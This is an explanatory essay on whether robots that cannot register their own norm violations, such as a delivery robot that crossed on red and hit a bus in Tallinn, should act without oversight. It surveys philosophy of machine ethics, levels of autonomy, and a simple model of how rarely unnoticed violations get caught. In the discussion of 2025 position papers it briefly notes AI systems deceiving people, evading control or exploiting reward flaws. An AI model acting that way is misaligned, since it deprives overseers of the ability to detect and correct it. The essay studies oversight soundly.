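# Can a robot that does not know it has broken a norm be trusted to act alone around people?

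## What does it mean for a robot to break a norm without knowing it?

Robots increasingly work around people, cleaning the floors of occupied homes and carrying groceries along city pavements. This work comes with rules that are not part of the task. Some are written, like the rule against crossing on a red light, and many are not, like the expectation that you knock before entering a bedroom. A robot can break one of these rules while completing its task without its software detecting a problem. Roboticists and philosophers disagree about whether people should let such a machine act alone. A street accident in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, is a useful first example because nearly every term in the dispute applies to it.

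### The collision in Tallinn

At around six in the evening on Monday 26 October 2026, after dark, a small delivery robot drove up Tehnika street to the pedestrian crossing at Luise street in central Tallinn. The robot was built by Starship Technologies, an Estonian company, and was working for the delivery platform Bolt. According to the municipal transport company, TLT, the robot entered the crossing on red, as the bus driver and other road users confirmed, and the driver of an approaching city bus braked sharply (ERR News, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Video from the bus shows the two colliding and the bus pushing the robot along the road. Several standing passengers fell. TLT put the number of injured at up to nine but, as Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) notes, released no details of their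 condition.

The accounts differ on what the robot did next. TLT says it left the scene before the police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," said Andrei Novikov, a member of the company's board. Starship disputes this. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, says in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that after the collision the robot contacted the back-office team, whose job was to get it off the road, and then waited by the kerb. He says it stayed for about ten minutes in all. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista also gives ten minutes, but says the robot stayed put first and contacted the support team afterwards. That would be worse for Starship, because nobody at the company would have heard from the robot for a stretch of rush hour. However, ERR quotes Aaviksoo at more length, and the Estonian version of its report, *Starship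 plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, also puts the contact first, so the robot probably contacted the team before it waited.

The bus had also left. Its driver asked the passengers whether anyone needed an ambulance, and nobody said yes. He rang the control centre, and together they decided to continue the route because the damage was slight and a stationary bus could have blocked traffic in the whole area. Aaviksoo says the situation looked clear from Starship's side because the bus had left and there were no police or rescue vehicles. Both the driver and Starship therefore took the lack of any sign of serious injury to mean that nobody was badly hurt. TLT later received a health complaint from a passenger.

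To explain why the robot crossed, Aaviksoo pointed to the darkness and to a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, which may have confused the system. From where the robot stood, the pedestrian and car signals also lined up, which made them harder to tell apart. El Cronista's English report adds that the "light sensor" did not work properly, but its Spanish report, *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó*, and Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin* say that the robot's light *sensitivity* failed. The difference matters because a technician can replace a faulty sensor, whereas every robot of the same design may share poor sensitivity. Aaviksoo told the broadcaster that the improvements would be mainly in software, which fits a sensitivity problem better than a broken sensor. All of this is the company's own early explanation, and the police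 were still investigating when it appeared.

Starship also said its robots had made eleven million autonomous deliveries in seven countries, travelled 24 million kilometres, and passed this crossing successfully more than 4,000 times (dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). How much such a record can prove is a separate question. The company routed its robots around the junction during its inquiry, according to the Russian-language report *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026).

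### Norms, violations and side effects

From here on, a *norm* means a rule, written or unwritten, that a community expects people, and the machines they send out, to follow. The Tallinn robot was subject to several written norms. When Estonia's parliament admitted delivery robots to the traffic law in 2017, it treated them rather like cyclists. The Õhtuleht report *KES ON SÜÜDI?* ("Who is at fault?"), written after a car knocked over a robot on another Tallinn crossing, quotes the rule that a robot may use a crossing but has no priority over a driver, unless the driver is turning into the road that the robot is crossing. Maria Pashkevich, who heads road safety at the Estonian Transport Administration, told ERR News that a robot must also make sure that it is safe to cross and must not endanger other road users. By contrast, most people would expect the driver to ask his passengers the question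 he asked, whether or not a statute required it.

A *violation* is an act that breaches a norm, whether or not the act is intended or causes harm. The robot would have committed the same violation at the red light if the street had been empty.

A *side effect* is a change that a robot causes outside its task and that its objective (the goal or score its software works towards) does not count. In Tallinn, one side effect led to another. The robot moved into the road, a bus driver braked, people inside the bus fell over, and the driver was so shaken that he did not want to finish his shift. A delivery robot's objective is very unlikely to count a bus driver's distress. Side effects need separate treatment from norm violations because many of them, such as wheel tracks in fresh snow, break no norm, and many violations leave no change behind.

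*Awareness* is the term most open to misunderstanding. Its meaning here is purely functional: a robot is aware of a violation if it holds the information that a norm was broken and can act on that information. This definition implies nothing about consciousness or guilt. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the robot's cameras captured a clear picture of the red light. The robot would still lack the information that a norm was broken unless something connected the red light with the rule and the rule with the robot's own movement. If a process made that connection but only recorded it in a log file that no other part of the system reads, the robot still could not act on it.

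An *unaware violation* is a breach that the robot does not register as a breach before, during or after the act. In Tallinn, the robot evidently registered something after the act, since Starship says it contacted the office. A jolt and a blocked wheel may be enough to reveal a collision, but they would not show that the light had been red, and Starship has not said that the robot ever had that information. On the published evidence, the robot registered the crash but not the violation. A robot that correctly detected the red light and crossed anyway, for example to clear the way for a fire engine, would have broken the same norm knowingly, and people would rightly judge that case by other standards.

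### Four ways of not knowing

A robot can fail to register a violation for quite different reasons. Household robots make the clearest examples.

- The norm is not represented. A vacuum cleaner whose software has no rule about privacy rolls into the bathroom while someone is showering.
- The norm is represented, but the software does not apply it here. A vacuum cleaner with a rule of silence between ten at night and seven in the morning starts up at noon beside a nurse who is asleep after a night shift.
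- The robot misreads the facts. A mopping robot has a rule to keep off carpets, and its camera classes a flat grey rug as tile.
- The robot never observes the effect. A mopping robot leaves a little too much water along a wall, and the water seeps under the skirting board and swells the floor of the next room.

It can be hard to tell an unapplied norm from misread facts. The sleeping nurse, for example, could be a gap in the rule or a fact that the robot missed. A rough test is to give the robot a correct description of the scene and see what it does. The mopping robot, told that the grey thing is a rug, goes around it, so it had misread the facts. The vacuum cleaner, told that a person is asleep on the sofa, still starts up, because its rule depends only on the time. With an unobserved effect, there may have been nothing to see at the time of the act, so the test is to tell the robot afterwards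 what happened next door and check whether its software would count that as a breach.

These failures have different remedies. An engineer can add a missing rule or widen the conditions of one that is too narrow. More rules won't help a robot that mistakes a rug for tile. A robot can learn that the floor is swollen only from another sensor or a person.

By this test, the robot that crossed on red in Tallinn misread the facts, if Starship's explanation holds. The company says the robot failed to recognise the signal, not that it lacked a rule about signals, and its several thousand earlier passages of the same crossing suggest that it did pay attention to lights. But Aaviksoo said that the absence of approaching vehicles may also have influenced its decision to cross. If the software treated the quiet road as evidence about the colour of a light it could not make out, it still misread the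 facts. If it treated the quiet road as a reason to cross whatever the light showed, it contained the norm but did not apply it. The public record does not settle which happened, and the difference would matter to anyone trying to fix the robot.

The injuries fall under the fourth heading. They happened inside the bus, and nothing in Aaviksoo's account of a clear situation suggests that either the robot or the people in the office detected them. So one accident can involve two kinds of not knowing, and fixing one would have left the other in place. A robot that always read traffic lights correctly might still swerve legally and make a bus brake.

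### What kind of agent is the robot?

In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of agent according to how ethics enters into what they do.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences, whether or not its makers considered them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey, which replaced enslaved boys in Qatar. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers built it to. A cash machine that pays out the right sum is honest in this sense, although it contains no representation of honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical concepts and reasons with them, roughly as a chess program represents positions and works out moves. A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and can justify them. The standard example is an ordinary adult human,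 and Moor connects this kind of agent with consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The Tallinn robot was an ethical-impact agent, because its actions affected the passengers. It was probably an implicit ethical agent too, because engineers had designed it to wait at red lights. Nothing Starship has published suggests that it was an explicit ethical agent, which would represent waiting as an *obligation* and could weigh that obligation against others or use it to classify its own conduct afterwards.

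A robot higher in Moor's classification might do better when a norm is missing or unapplied. If it can reason from a general norm about disturbing people, it has at least a chance of acting correctly around the sleeping nurse. But an explicit ethical agent that mistook the light for green would have reasoned correctly that it was free to go. Even a full ethical agent cannot learn the facts of a situation from its ethics. The bus driver, on Novikov's account, may not have been able to tell at first whether the thing in front of him was a robot, an animal or a cyclist, but he suspected that he might have hurt someone and asked. Moor's four kinds do not isolate this habit of checking for effects he could not see from his seat, though it bears more directly on unaware violations than the ability to justify a judgement does.

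### Autonomy and oversight

How much a machine understands norms is separate from how much people let it do alone. A bathroom fan, for example, understands no norms but runs for years without supervision.

Engineers often rate autonomy on a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 and that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens took up in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves, or it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At step seven, the computer acts and then always informs the person. At step eight it informs the person only if asked, and at step nine only if it decides to. At step ten it ignores the person. A robot at step nine will not report a violation it never registered, so for these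 violations step nine has the same effect as step ten.

Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 158* (2026) describes Starship's fleet of more than 2,700 robots as operating "fully independently". Aaviksoo says the robots generally move by themselves, but an office team connects to one and takes over if necessary, for safety or because of an incident. Nobody watches each robot all the time, which he says would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable with several thousand of them.

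A robot has *full autonomy*, as used here, when no person can both notice and correct it while it acts. The term describes a situation rather than a type of machine, so the same robot can be fully autonomous as it rolls into the road and under the control of someone in an office minutes later. The bus driver noticed the robot soon enough but could correct only his bus, so the robot was still fully autonomous. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz would withhold full autonomy in this sense from robots that cannot tell when they have broken a norm.

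*Oversight* is any arrangement by which people approve, watch, stop or later review what a robot does. *Approval beforehand* can be a click for each crossing or a broader list of permitted streets. Starship's detour around the junction was the broader kind. *Live watching* means that a person follows the robot as it acts and can intervene, though sometimes only in limited ways. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (2026) reports that a taxi driven by a remote human operator collided with a car in Tallinn on 23 July, three months before the bus accident. The taxi had almost no autonomy, but according to LASI.LV's *Tālvadības taksometra avārija*, it crossed the stop line on red and halted at the pedestrian crossing, and the operator then decided to go on. Someone sitting in the taxi could press the brake but had no say in whether it drove on.

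*Later review* covers inquiries, insurance claims and public registers such as the AI Incident Database, whose page *Starship Technologies* lists the Tallinn collision as incident 1831. A robot subject only to later review still counts as fully autonomous, because the review comes after the act. Such review depends on somebody noticing what happened, as Estonian law shows. Pashkevich explained that if a crash injures someone and the robot's operator can recognise this, for example through a camera, the operator must notify the emergency centre. An operator who cannot recognise it appears to have no such duty. She also said that her administration's register listed no delivery-robot accidents with human casualties, but that some may have happened without reaching the police. The police learned of the Tallinn collision because a camera on the bus was running and people fell. If the same robot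 had met the same red light on an empty street, its passage might well have been recorded as successful.

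## Why would not knowing be a reason to withhold autonomy?

If a delivery robot crosses an empty street on red and the company logs the trip as a success, nobody gets hurt. But no engineer looks into it either, and the robot will probably do the same thing the next night. The case for withholding autonomy from robots that cannot register their own violations is mostly about that next night. In steps, it goes like this:

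1. The world is open. A robot that works among people will meet things and events that its designers did not foresee.
2. Designers can build in precautions only for the cases they foresee.
3. So the robot will sometimes break a norm despite its precautions.
4. Deliberately stopping a violation, repairing the damage, reporting it or learning from it all require that something notices the violation.
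5. A robot that is unaware of a violation has not noticed it.
6. So something outside the robot has to notice, or the violations will go on uncorrected.
7. A fully autonomous robot has nobody outside it who can notice and correct it while it acts. So people should not give full autonomy to a robot that cannot register its own violations.

The third step does not strictly follow from the first two, because many surprises are harmless. A vacuum cleaner can encounter a kind of chair that did not exist when its designers wrote the software, and go round it. The step is still plausible because, with enough repetition, even rare breaches are likely to happen. Starship claims eleven million deliveries, so a breach that came up once in a million deliveries would have come up about eleven times by now. The step is weaker for machines with narrower surroundings, and may not hold for a lift, which deals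 only with floors, doors and loads.

The fourth step includes the word "deliberately" because violations sometimes end by luck, which nobody can count on. A mopping robot that is soaking a skirting board stops when its tank is empty. A software update meant to improve a car's night vision might also stop it from running red lights, even if nobody at the company knew about the problem.

### Scheutz's robots

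Most of these premises appear in Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, a book chapter from 2014. He takes it as self-evident that robots will sometimes make bad decisions, because designers cannot anticipate every situation. He thinks that robots' ability to learn makes this worse, since it gives designers even less control over what they do. This is compatible with his complaint that robots cannot learn from the harm they do, because a robot can learn from some results of its actions and not from others. For example, a delivery robot that learned from its delivery times but not from running red lights could come to prefer the crossings where it runs them.

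Ordinary robots avoid obstacles, and some can detect that part of their software has crashed and restart it. Scheutz gives examples where such precautions don't help. In one, a cat jumps onto a stationary vacuum robot. The robot sets off quickly, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. In another, a warehouse worker is about to dash past a delivery robot. The robot's obstacle avoidance reacts to the worker by bringing the robot to a sudden stop, and the worker runs into it. Scheutz says these cases are hypothetical but "not unlikely". He writes that the robots are "blissfully unaware" of any harm and so cannot learn to avoid it.

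The warehouse robot is the harder case for an engineer because its safety system worked. If its software logged the episode, it would presumably record an avoided collision. Improving the obstacle avoidance would only make the robot stop short more consistently.

It is less clear that either robot broke a norm. Few households have a rule against starting a vacuum cleaner with a cat on top. In the terms used here, the sprained ankle is a side effect, and it may or may not also be a violation. Scheutz's examples are about harm, but he concludes that current robots cannot detect whether they have committed a "moral violation". His argument still holds, because nobody can repair or learn from an unnoticed harm either. But harms and violations need different detectors. A robot that listened for yelps might notice the harm to the cat but would miss running a red light on an empty street, while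 one that checked its path against the traffic code would detect the red light and miss the harm to the cat.

In this chapter Scheutz does not take the last step of the argument. He dismisses a ban on autonomous robots as "not realistic". He wants robots with *moral competence*, meaning that they represent norms explicitly, reason with them, and can detect and resolve morally charged situations roughly as people do. *Think and Do the Right Thing*, a companion paper he wrote with Malle the same year, includes in this competence the ability to detect that someone is violating a norm and to monitor whether one's own conduct conforms. Scheutz and Malle say that following a fixed set of rules is not enough. Scheutz's remedy is therefore to make the fifth premise false by building robots that notice when they break a norm.

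That remedy has two weaknesses as an answer to unaware violations. First, both papers base much of their case for moral competence on dilemmas. In one dilemma, a care robot must get a supervisor's permission before giving a patient painkillers, but the patient is in agony and the connection is down. The robot will breach an obligation whatever it does, but it has both obligations stored and can work out that they conflict, so it needs better judgement rather than more awareness. Second, Scheutz expressly leaves aside the perceptual abilities that a robot would need to recognise a situation as morally charged. That is reasonable in a chapter about decision-making, but it excludes the kind of failure that Starship describes in Tallinn.

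### Those who would withhold autonomy

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, also starts from robots' lack of moral competence but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she considers whether to keep trying to build ethical robots or to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She sees some value in both but calls the second "the more responsible choice".

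Part of Sharkey's reasoning is about unawareness. She asks how a robot could recognise harm, and how it could look after an old person well without understanding how its actions affect them. She also reports a criticism by the ethicist Keith Miller and his colleagues of some experimental robots that block another robot's path to stop it rolling into a hole. These robots keep no record of their past decisions and outcomes, so they cannot reconsider a decision in light of its results. Miller's group argues that such a machine has not made an ethical decision. Other parts of Sharkey's case, such as the doubt that something without a living body could care about anyone, would still apply to a robot that registered every breach.

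Sharkey would withhold certain jobs from robots, such as minding children or choosing whom to shoot, and leave them free to do others. Scheutz thinks that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. If he is right, her boundary is hard to draw because no job is entirely safe, as the vacuum robot shows. Her approach still has some merit, since a robot nanny would face such decisions all day and could cause far worse harm than a sprained ankle.

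In 2025 three position papers argued against full autonomy in more general terms. They mainly discuss software agents, programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks, though all three also mention robots or other physical machines. They use the term "full autonomy" in different senses, and unawareness is only a small part of their case against it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much control people have given up. The top level, full autonomy, covers systems that can write and run their own code beyond the limits their developers set. They find no clear benefit in building such systems, and prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control. A pavement robot that only runs its makers' code is not fully autonomous by this definition, even if nobody watches it for weeks, so their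 objection would not apply to it.

Some of their reasons do apply to such a robot. They warn that inconsistent behaviour can create safety problems if it goes unnoticed. They also point out that an agent which uses a computer through the same screens as a person can delete files or spend money without setting off any warning system. Outsiders may then fail to notice the problem, whether or not the agent knows it has broken a norm. Most of their other reasons have little to do with unawareness. They include criminals hijacking an agent, leaks of private data, people becoming emotionally dependent on humanlike systems, and job losses.

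*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives and works without "responsible human oversight", which a robot vacuum cleaner does not come close to doing. The paper gives twelve arguments, and several are about AI systems that deceive people, evade control or exploit flaws in their own reward. The argument from unawareness does not fit an AI that hides what it is doing from its overseers, because such an AI seems to know that they would object. The paper's argument about bias is closer, because a system can reproduce a prejudice in its training data without anything in the system marking the result as unfair. Another argument concerns users who accept an AI's decisions without checking them, which makes it less likely that a person will catch what the AI misses. The last argument rests on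 an OECD count of AI incidents in the international press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose to over 600 after February 2023. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it is poor evidence either way about unnoticed ones.

The third paper, *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to build systems in which people and agents work together before they aim for autonomy. Two of its three main reasons are that language models make things up and that nobody can say who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm. The third, which is closer to the subject here, is that people's instructions leave a lot out, and an agent without the common sense to fill the gaps may do the wrong thing. The paper suggests that the agent can ask for clarification, which works if the agent detects the gap. An agent that takes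 "clean the bathroom" to be a complete instruction has no reason to ask whether anyone is in there. The paper also warns that misaligned behaviour can go undetected without monitoring, and that an agent's biases may go uncorrected without human feedback, which is very close to the sixth step above.

These papers support the argument from unawareness less than their titles suggest. A reader could accept nearly all of their claims and still let an unaware delivery robot work alone. Rejecting most of the claims would not rule out worrying about the robot either.

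### How many violations before somebody notices?

A calculation shows how much the number of violations depends on outside detection. Suppose a robot has a fault that makes it break the same norm repeatedly. Someone or something able to correct the fault notices each violation with independent probability *d*, and an engineer then fixes the fault at once. How many violations should we expect, up to and including the first one noticed?

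Call the number *E*. One violation happens in any case. With probability 1 − *d* it passes unnoticed, and everyone is back where they started. So

*E* = 1 + (1 − *d*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*d*.

The expected number of violations up to and including the first one noticed is 2 if *d* is 0.5, and 100 if *d* is 0.01, with 99 of those going unrecorded. The actual number can be much higher. At *d* = 0.01, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the first 300 violations all go unnoticed. At *d* = 0, nobody ever fixes the fault. An unaware robot adds nothing to *d* because it cannot report its own violations, so someone or something else has to detect them.

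These assumptions are generous, because many people who notice a violation are unable to correct it. If half of all red-light crossings have a witness but only one witness in ten tells the company, *d* is 0.05 and the expected number of violations per fault is 20. Using an average *d* can also underestimate the number of violations. Suppose half of a robot's faults are conspicuous, with *d* = 0.99, and half are nearly invisible, with *d* = 0.01. The average *d* is 0.5, which would imply two violations per fault. The actual average is just over 50, and the nearly invisible faults account for almost all of those violations.

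A fault shared by a fleet is caught sooner than a fault in a single robot. At *d* = 0.01, a robot that breaks a norm once a day takes 100 days on average to get caught, while a thousand robots with the same fault take two and a half hours. This helps if one report leads to a fix for all of them, but if the fix takes a week, the robots commit another 7,000 violations before it arrives. For a large fleet, the speed of repair can matter more than *d*.

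A low *d* also makes a robot look more reliable than it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents earn their autonomy, with people relaxing the requirement to approve what they do as they demonstrate reliability. Suppose a robot breaks a norm on one trip in a hundred, or about ten times in a thousand trips. The chance that all ten violations go unnoticed is about 0.1 per cent if *d* is 0.5, but 90 per cent if *d* is 0.01. In the second case, the robot will very likely gain autonomy with no violations on its record. The recommendation is still sensible, but anyone who follows it has to estimate *d* separately, for example by staging violations and counting how many get reported.

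The same problem affects the formula that Zou and colleagues offer for deciding how much human involvement a system needs. They define its utility as *U* = *V* · *S* − *C<sub>h</sub>* − *C<sub>e</sub>*, where *V* is the value of a successful task, *S* the success rate, *C<sub>h</sub>* the cost of the people involved and *C<sub>e</sub>* the cost of errors. The right amount of human involvement is the amount that maximizes *U*, and they expect it to fall as AI improves. Suppose a company's robots cause ten violations a month, each of which costs somebody 50 euros, and the company hears about only one. It records an error cost of 50 euros instead of 500. A supervisor who could prevent all ten violations for 200 euros would be worth the money, but would seem too expensive based on the company's records. Unnoticed violations also count as successes, which inflates *S*. A company that uses its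 own records in the formula will therefore tend to conclude that it needs fewer people than it does.

### Does anyone have to be watching?

The argument shows that something outside an unaware robot has to notice its violations. It does not yet follow that a person must be watching at the time, which the last step requires. An inspector who goes through the robot's recordings every Friday would also notice violations, and the robot would still act with full autonomy.

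People also rely on others to notice faults they cannot see themselves. A driver cannot see that her own brake light has failed, but the driver behind may flash his headlights, or a mechanic may find the fault at the next inspection. We let people drive unsupervised even though they can miss such faults.

How soon someone must notice a violation depends on what they need to do about it. An engineer can correct a fault using a report that is months old, although violations will have continued in the meantime. To repair harm, someone must notice it while it can still be repaired. If the cat's owner sees the cat limping that evening, she can still take it to the vet in time. Only stopping a violation always requires detecting it as it happens, and even then the detector can be a machine, such as a pressure strip that cuts the motor when it touches a leg.

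The Singapore document takes a similarly broad view of oversight. It holds that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, and it lists approval at set checkpoints, live monitoring, review in batches and AI-assisted oversight. The choice should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Even the story at the end of Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 paper fits this view. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing one warning system with another. The paper uses the story to support keeping people involved, but the story supports having a second, independent source of information at least as strongly.

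*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which shares two authors with that earlier paper, argues that tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that people who review only an agent's outputs miss errors. It concludes that someone has to assess the agent's actions in real time, although it also argues that the job as currently designed wears down the skills it requires. The first point is the same as Scheutz's about the open world, and it is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The second counts against reviewing outputs, such as a list of completed deliveries, but counts for less against an inspector who goes through the camera footage and can see the colour of the light.

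Their conclusion is strongest for errors they call "costly or irreversible". The calculation above supports this, because 1/*d* is never less than 1, so even perfect detection after the fact allows the first violation. If that violation could kill someone, a later review would come too late for the victim. The argument for withholding full autonomy therefore needs a further premise, that some of the robot's likely violations are too serious to allow even once and that only a person could stop them in time. This may well be true of a two-tonne vehicle in a crowd, but it is much less plausible for a vacuum cleaner.

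Live watching also does not guarantee a high *d*. Someone watching through a forward-facing camera on the vacuum robot would have seen the carpet and the furniture legs but, like the robot's software, would not have detected the cat on top of it.

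## Can a machine be trusted without any grasp of norms?

People ride in lifts without an operator and, in some cities, on underground trains without a driver. Neither machine represents any norms. A lift's controller has no rule about holding the door for a neighbour with heavy shopping, and few people would feel safer if it did. If ignorance of norms is a reason to withhold autonomy, it seems that lifts should have attendants again.

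The main objection to the argument from unawareness is that a machine can be made safe without any grasp of norms. A similar objection appears in the debate about whether to build moral machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) points out that many machines can hurt people, and that the usual remedy is a safety feature or a limit on where the machine is used. Lift doors have sensors to keep them from closing on people, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. None of these measures requires the machine to reason about ethics.

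The objection shows that a machine need not understand norms before it may act alone. But the argument from unawareness requires only that something notice when the machine breaks a norm. Whether lifts are a counterexample to this weaker requirement depends on why it is reasonable to ride in one.

### What makes a lift safe to ride alone

A lift works in a closed setting, because its car travels in a shaft that nothing else uses and the public reaches it only through the doors. An underground railway is larger but similar, with its trains in tunnels or behind fences. Engineers can list the hazards in such a setting. A lift car can fall, move with its doors open, close them on someone's arm or take on too many people. Each hazard has its own device, such as a brake, an interlock or a load sensor, and an inspector can test each device separately. The results stay informative because the shaft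 changes little from month to month.

If something happens that is not on the list, the lift can usually stop. The passengers may be delayed and annoyed, but they are seldom hurt, except in a fire. They also know that something has gone wrong. If a lift stops thirty centimetres below the landing, the passenger is standing next to an alarm button and has good reason to press it, so the detection probability *d* is high.

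Even a lift is partly aware in the functional sense. When overloaded, it detects that the load is above the limit and stays where it is. It represents only a weight, but the designers chose that weight to stand in for a rule. They did the same for nearly every rule that matters in a shaft, so the lift relies on sensors for the few things it needs to detect.

### Pavements and homes

Robbins uses the term *envelopment* for putting a machine in a space that keeps it apart from people, an approach Formosa and Ryan discuss in *Making Moral Machines*. A dishwasher works inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing up at a sink might hit somebody by accident. For a self-driving car, the box would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and with special signs that the car could read in any weather. Envelopment is harder on pavements, which don't have walls that keep everyone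 else out, and a little easier in homes, where a closed bathroom door keeps a vacuum robot out more dependably than any rule about privacy.

Formosa and Ryan reply that zones like these would limit the use of cars that could save many lives, and that a person or animal could still break in. The first objection is much weaker for a delivery robot, because keeping it out of a city centre would inconvenience people but probably not cause any deaths. The second applies to both. But envelopment can also be partial. A traffic light could transmit its colour by radio, so that a robot would not have to pick it out against a lit billboard. This would control one part of the robot's surroundings, as a lift shaft does for a lift, but the bus would still be there.

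The list of hazards is harder to reproduce. Starship's engineers can now add a billboard behind a traffic light to theirs, but shopkeepers will keep putting up new signs. Inspection is also less effective, for the same reason. If the company's explanation is right, the robot, the darkness and the layout of the junction together caused the misreading, so a technician who checked the robot in a workshop might have found nothing wrong.

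Stopping can be dangerous, as it was for Scheutz's warehouse worker. A robot that stops in the middle of a crossing is an obstacle. Something must also trigger the stop, and nothing will if the robot has mistaken a red light for a green one. The person who suffers from a delivery robot's mistake is often a bystander, so the customer still gets the groceries and has no reason to complain.

A driverless underground train's safety seems to depend more on its enclosure than on its fixed rules. Another objection to comparing trains with robots is that they are different kinds of machine. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, call such a train *automated* rather than autonomous because it follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation. An autonomous robot makes its own decisions and usually learns. This distinction affects what designers can predict, but it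 doesn't explain much about the red light. A robot with completely fixed rules could have misread the light too, and a learning robot in a sealed hall might have nobody to harm.

In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a collection of replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas expects robots to need moral reasoning of their own once they can learn about any kind of fact and move around freely. A cash machine deals with few kinds of fact and few moral rules, so its designers can do all the ethical thinking in advance. A pavement robot has much of the freedom of movement Rosas describes, but its knowledge is narrower and its software is more like a cash machine's.

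People need not eliminate every risk before they let a robot act alone. Van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builders keep the drops low and the ground soft, and they put up signs asking parents to stay close. The comparison is fair and supports the case for small, slow robots. But a playground also relies on adults watching, and a child who falls usually makes a noise that alerts them. A robot acting alone may have no supervisor, and it can't report breaking a norm if it doesn't know it has done so.

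### Relying on a machine and trusting it

So far, "trust" has meant only being willing to let a machine work unsupervised. Philosophers often mean more than this. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite a distinction from Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. We are disappointed when something we relied on lets us down, but we feel betrayed when someone we trusted does. A woman whose alarm clock fails is disappointed, but she may feel betrayed if her husband promised to wake her and didn't bother. *Reliance*, in this sense, means depending on a thing to work as expected without assuming it has made any commitment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that we can only rely on inanimate objects, not trust them.

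Formosa and Ryan describe two dimensions of trust, one based on predictability and the other on understanding why somebody acts as they do. They argue that a robot that acted on moral principles might earn the second kind as well, and that since people already blame robots, they can also trust them and feel let down. This last step is weak, because feeling betrayed by a machine, as people do when they swear at a printer, doesn't show that the machine had promised them anything. Formosa and Ryan also concede that the two dimensions can conflict. For example, a bomb that checks for children before exploding is harder to predict than one that simply explodes.

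When you rely on something, your evidence covers the conditions in which people have tried it. Trusting a babysitter also means expecting her to handle things neither of you mentioned, and to phone you if your son falls down the stairs. A robot that doesn't register the fall won't phone. You can still rely on it for what it has done well before, but someone else has to notice accidents and tell you about them.

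The word "trust" also affects whom people hold to account. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the process of development. An algorithm would have to be open to scrutiny, designers would need a code of conduct, and the process would need standards and certificates. A company can make a commitment and break it, so trust in Baier's sense can apply to it. People then have to ask whether they can rely on the robot, and whether they can trust the company to find out when they can't.

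The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing in the same collection as Rosas, says that an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot "why did you just do that?" and get a plain answer. If the robot keeps behaving as she expects, she may come to trust it, though he doubts that her trust will have much to do with the robot's ethics. Explanations would make a robot easier to predict, but they would not reveal a violation it was unaware of, because it can explain only what it has registered. A robot that had mistaken a red light for green would say that it crossed because the light was green.

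### The case against moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They take Scheutz, one of the people they criticize, to mean that every robot that might cause harm needs moral competence. On that view, factory robots would need it, and so would an internet-connected kettle if harm includes the theft of personal data. They find this untenable. A therapy dog in a care home works in a morally charged setting, they add, but its handlers train it to be safe without expecting it to reason about right and wrong.

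They also doubt that moral reasoning would do much good. Calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them. People who hand over moral decisions may get worse at making their own. The right decision is also often unclear. In one of their examples, a car with a built-in breathalyser refuses to start for a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner. The car correctly detects that she is over the limit, but it does not detect that she is in danger, which would change most people's minds about whether she should drive.

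Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they argue that safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who also contributes to Poulsen and colleagues' collection, gives an example of the last kind. A robot feeds a very weak patient without ever hurting her. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, and the robot goes on feeding her. A safety inspector might find nothing wrong with the robot, but it has violated a norm that many people hold dear and will do so again each time it feeds her.

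Fossa's case shows that a safe robot can gravely violate norms without detecting it, but not that the robot has to reason about the ethics of dying. A much simpler machine could detect that the patient has turned her head away, stop and call a nurse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally without live human input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. The simpler machine would not obviously count as one. People could therefore accept the moratorium and still demand robots that detect when something is wrong, just as they demand lift doors with sensors.

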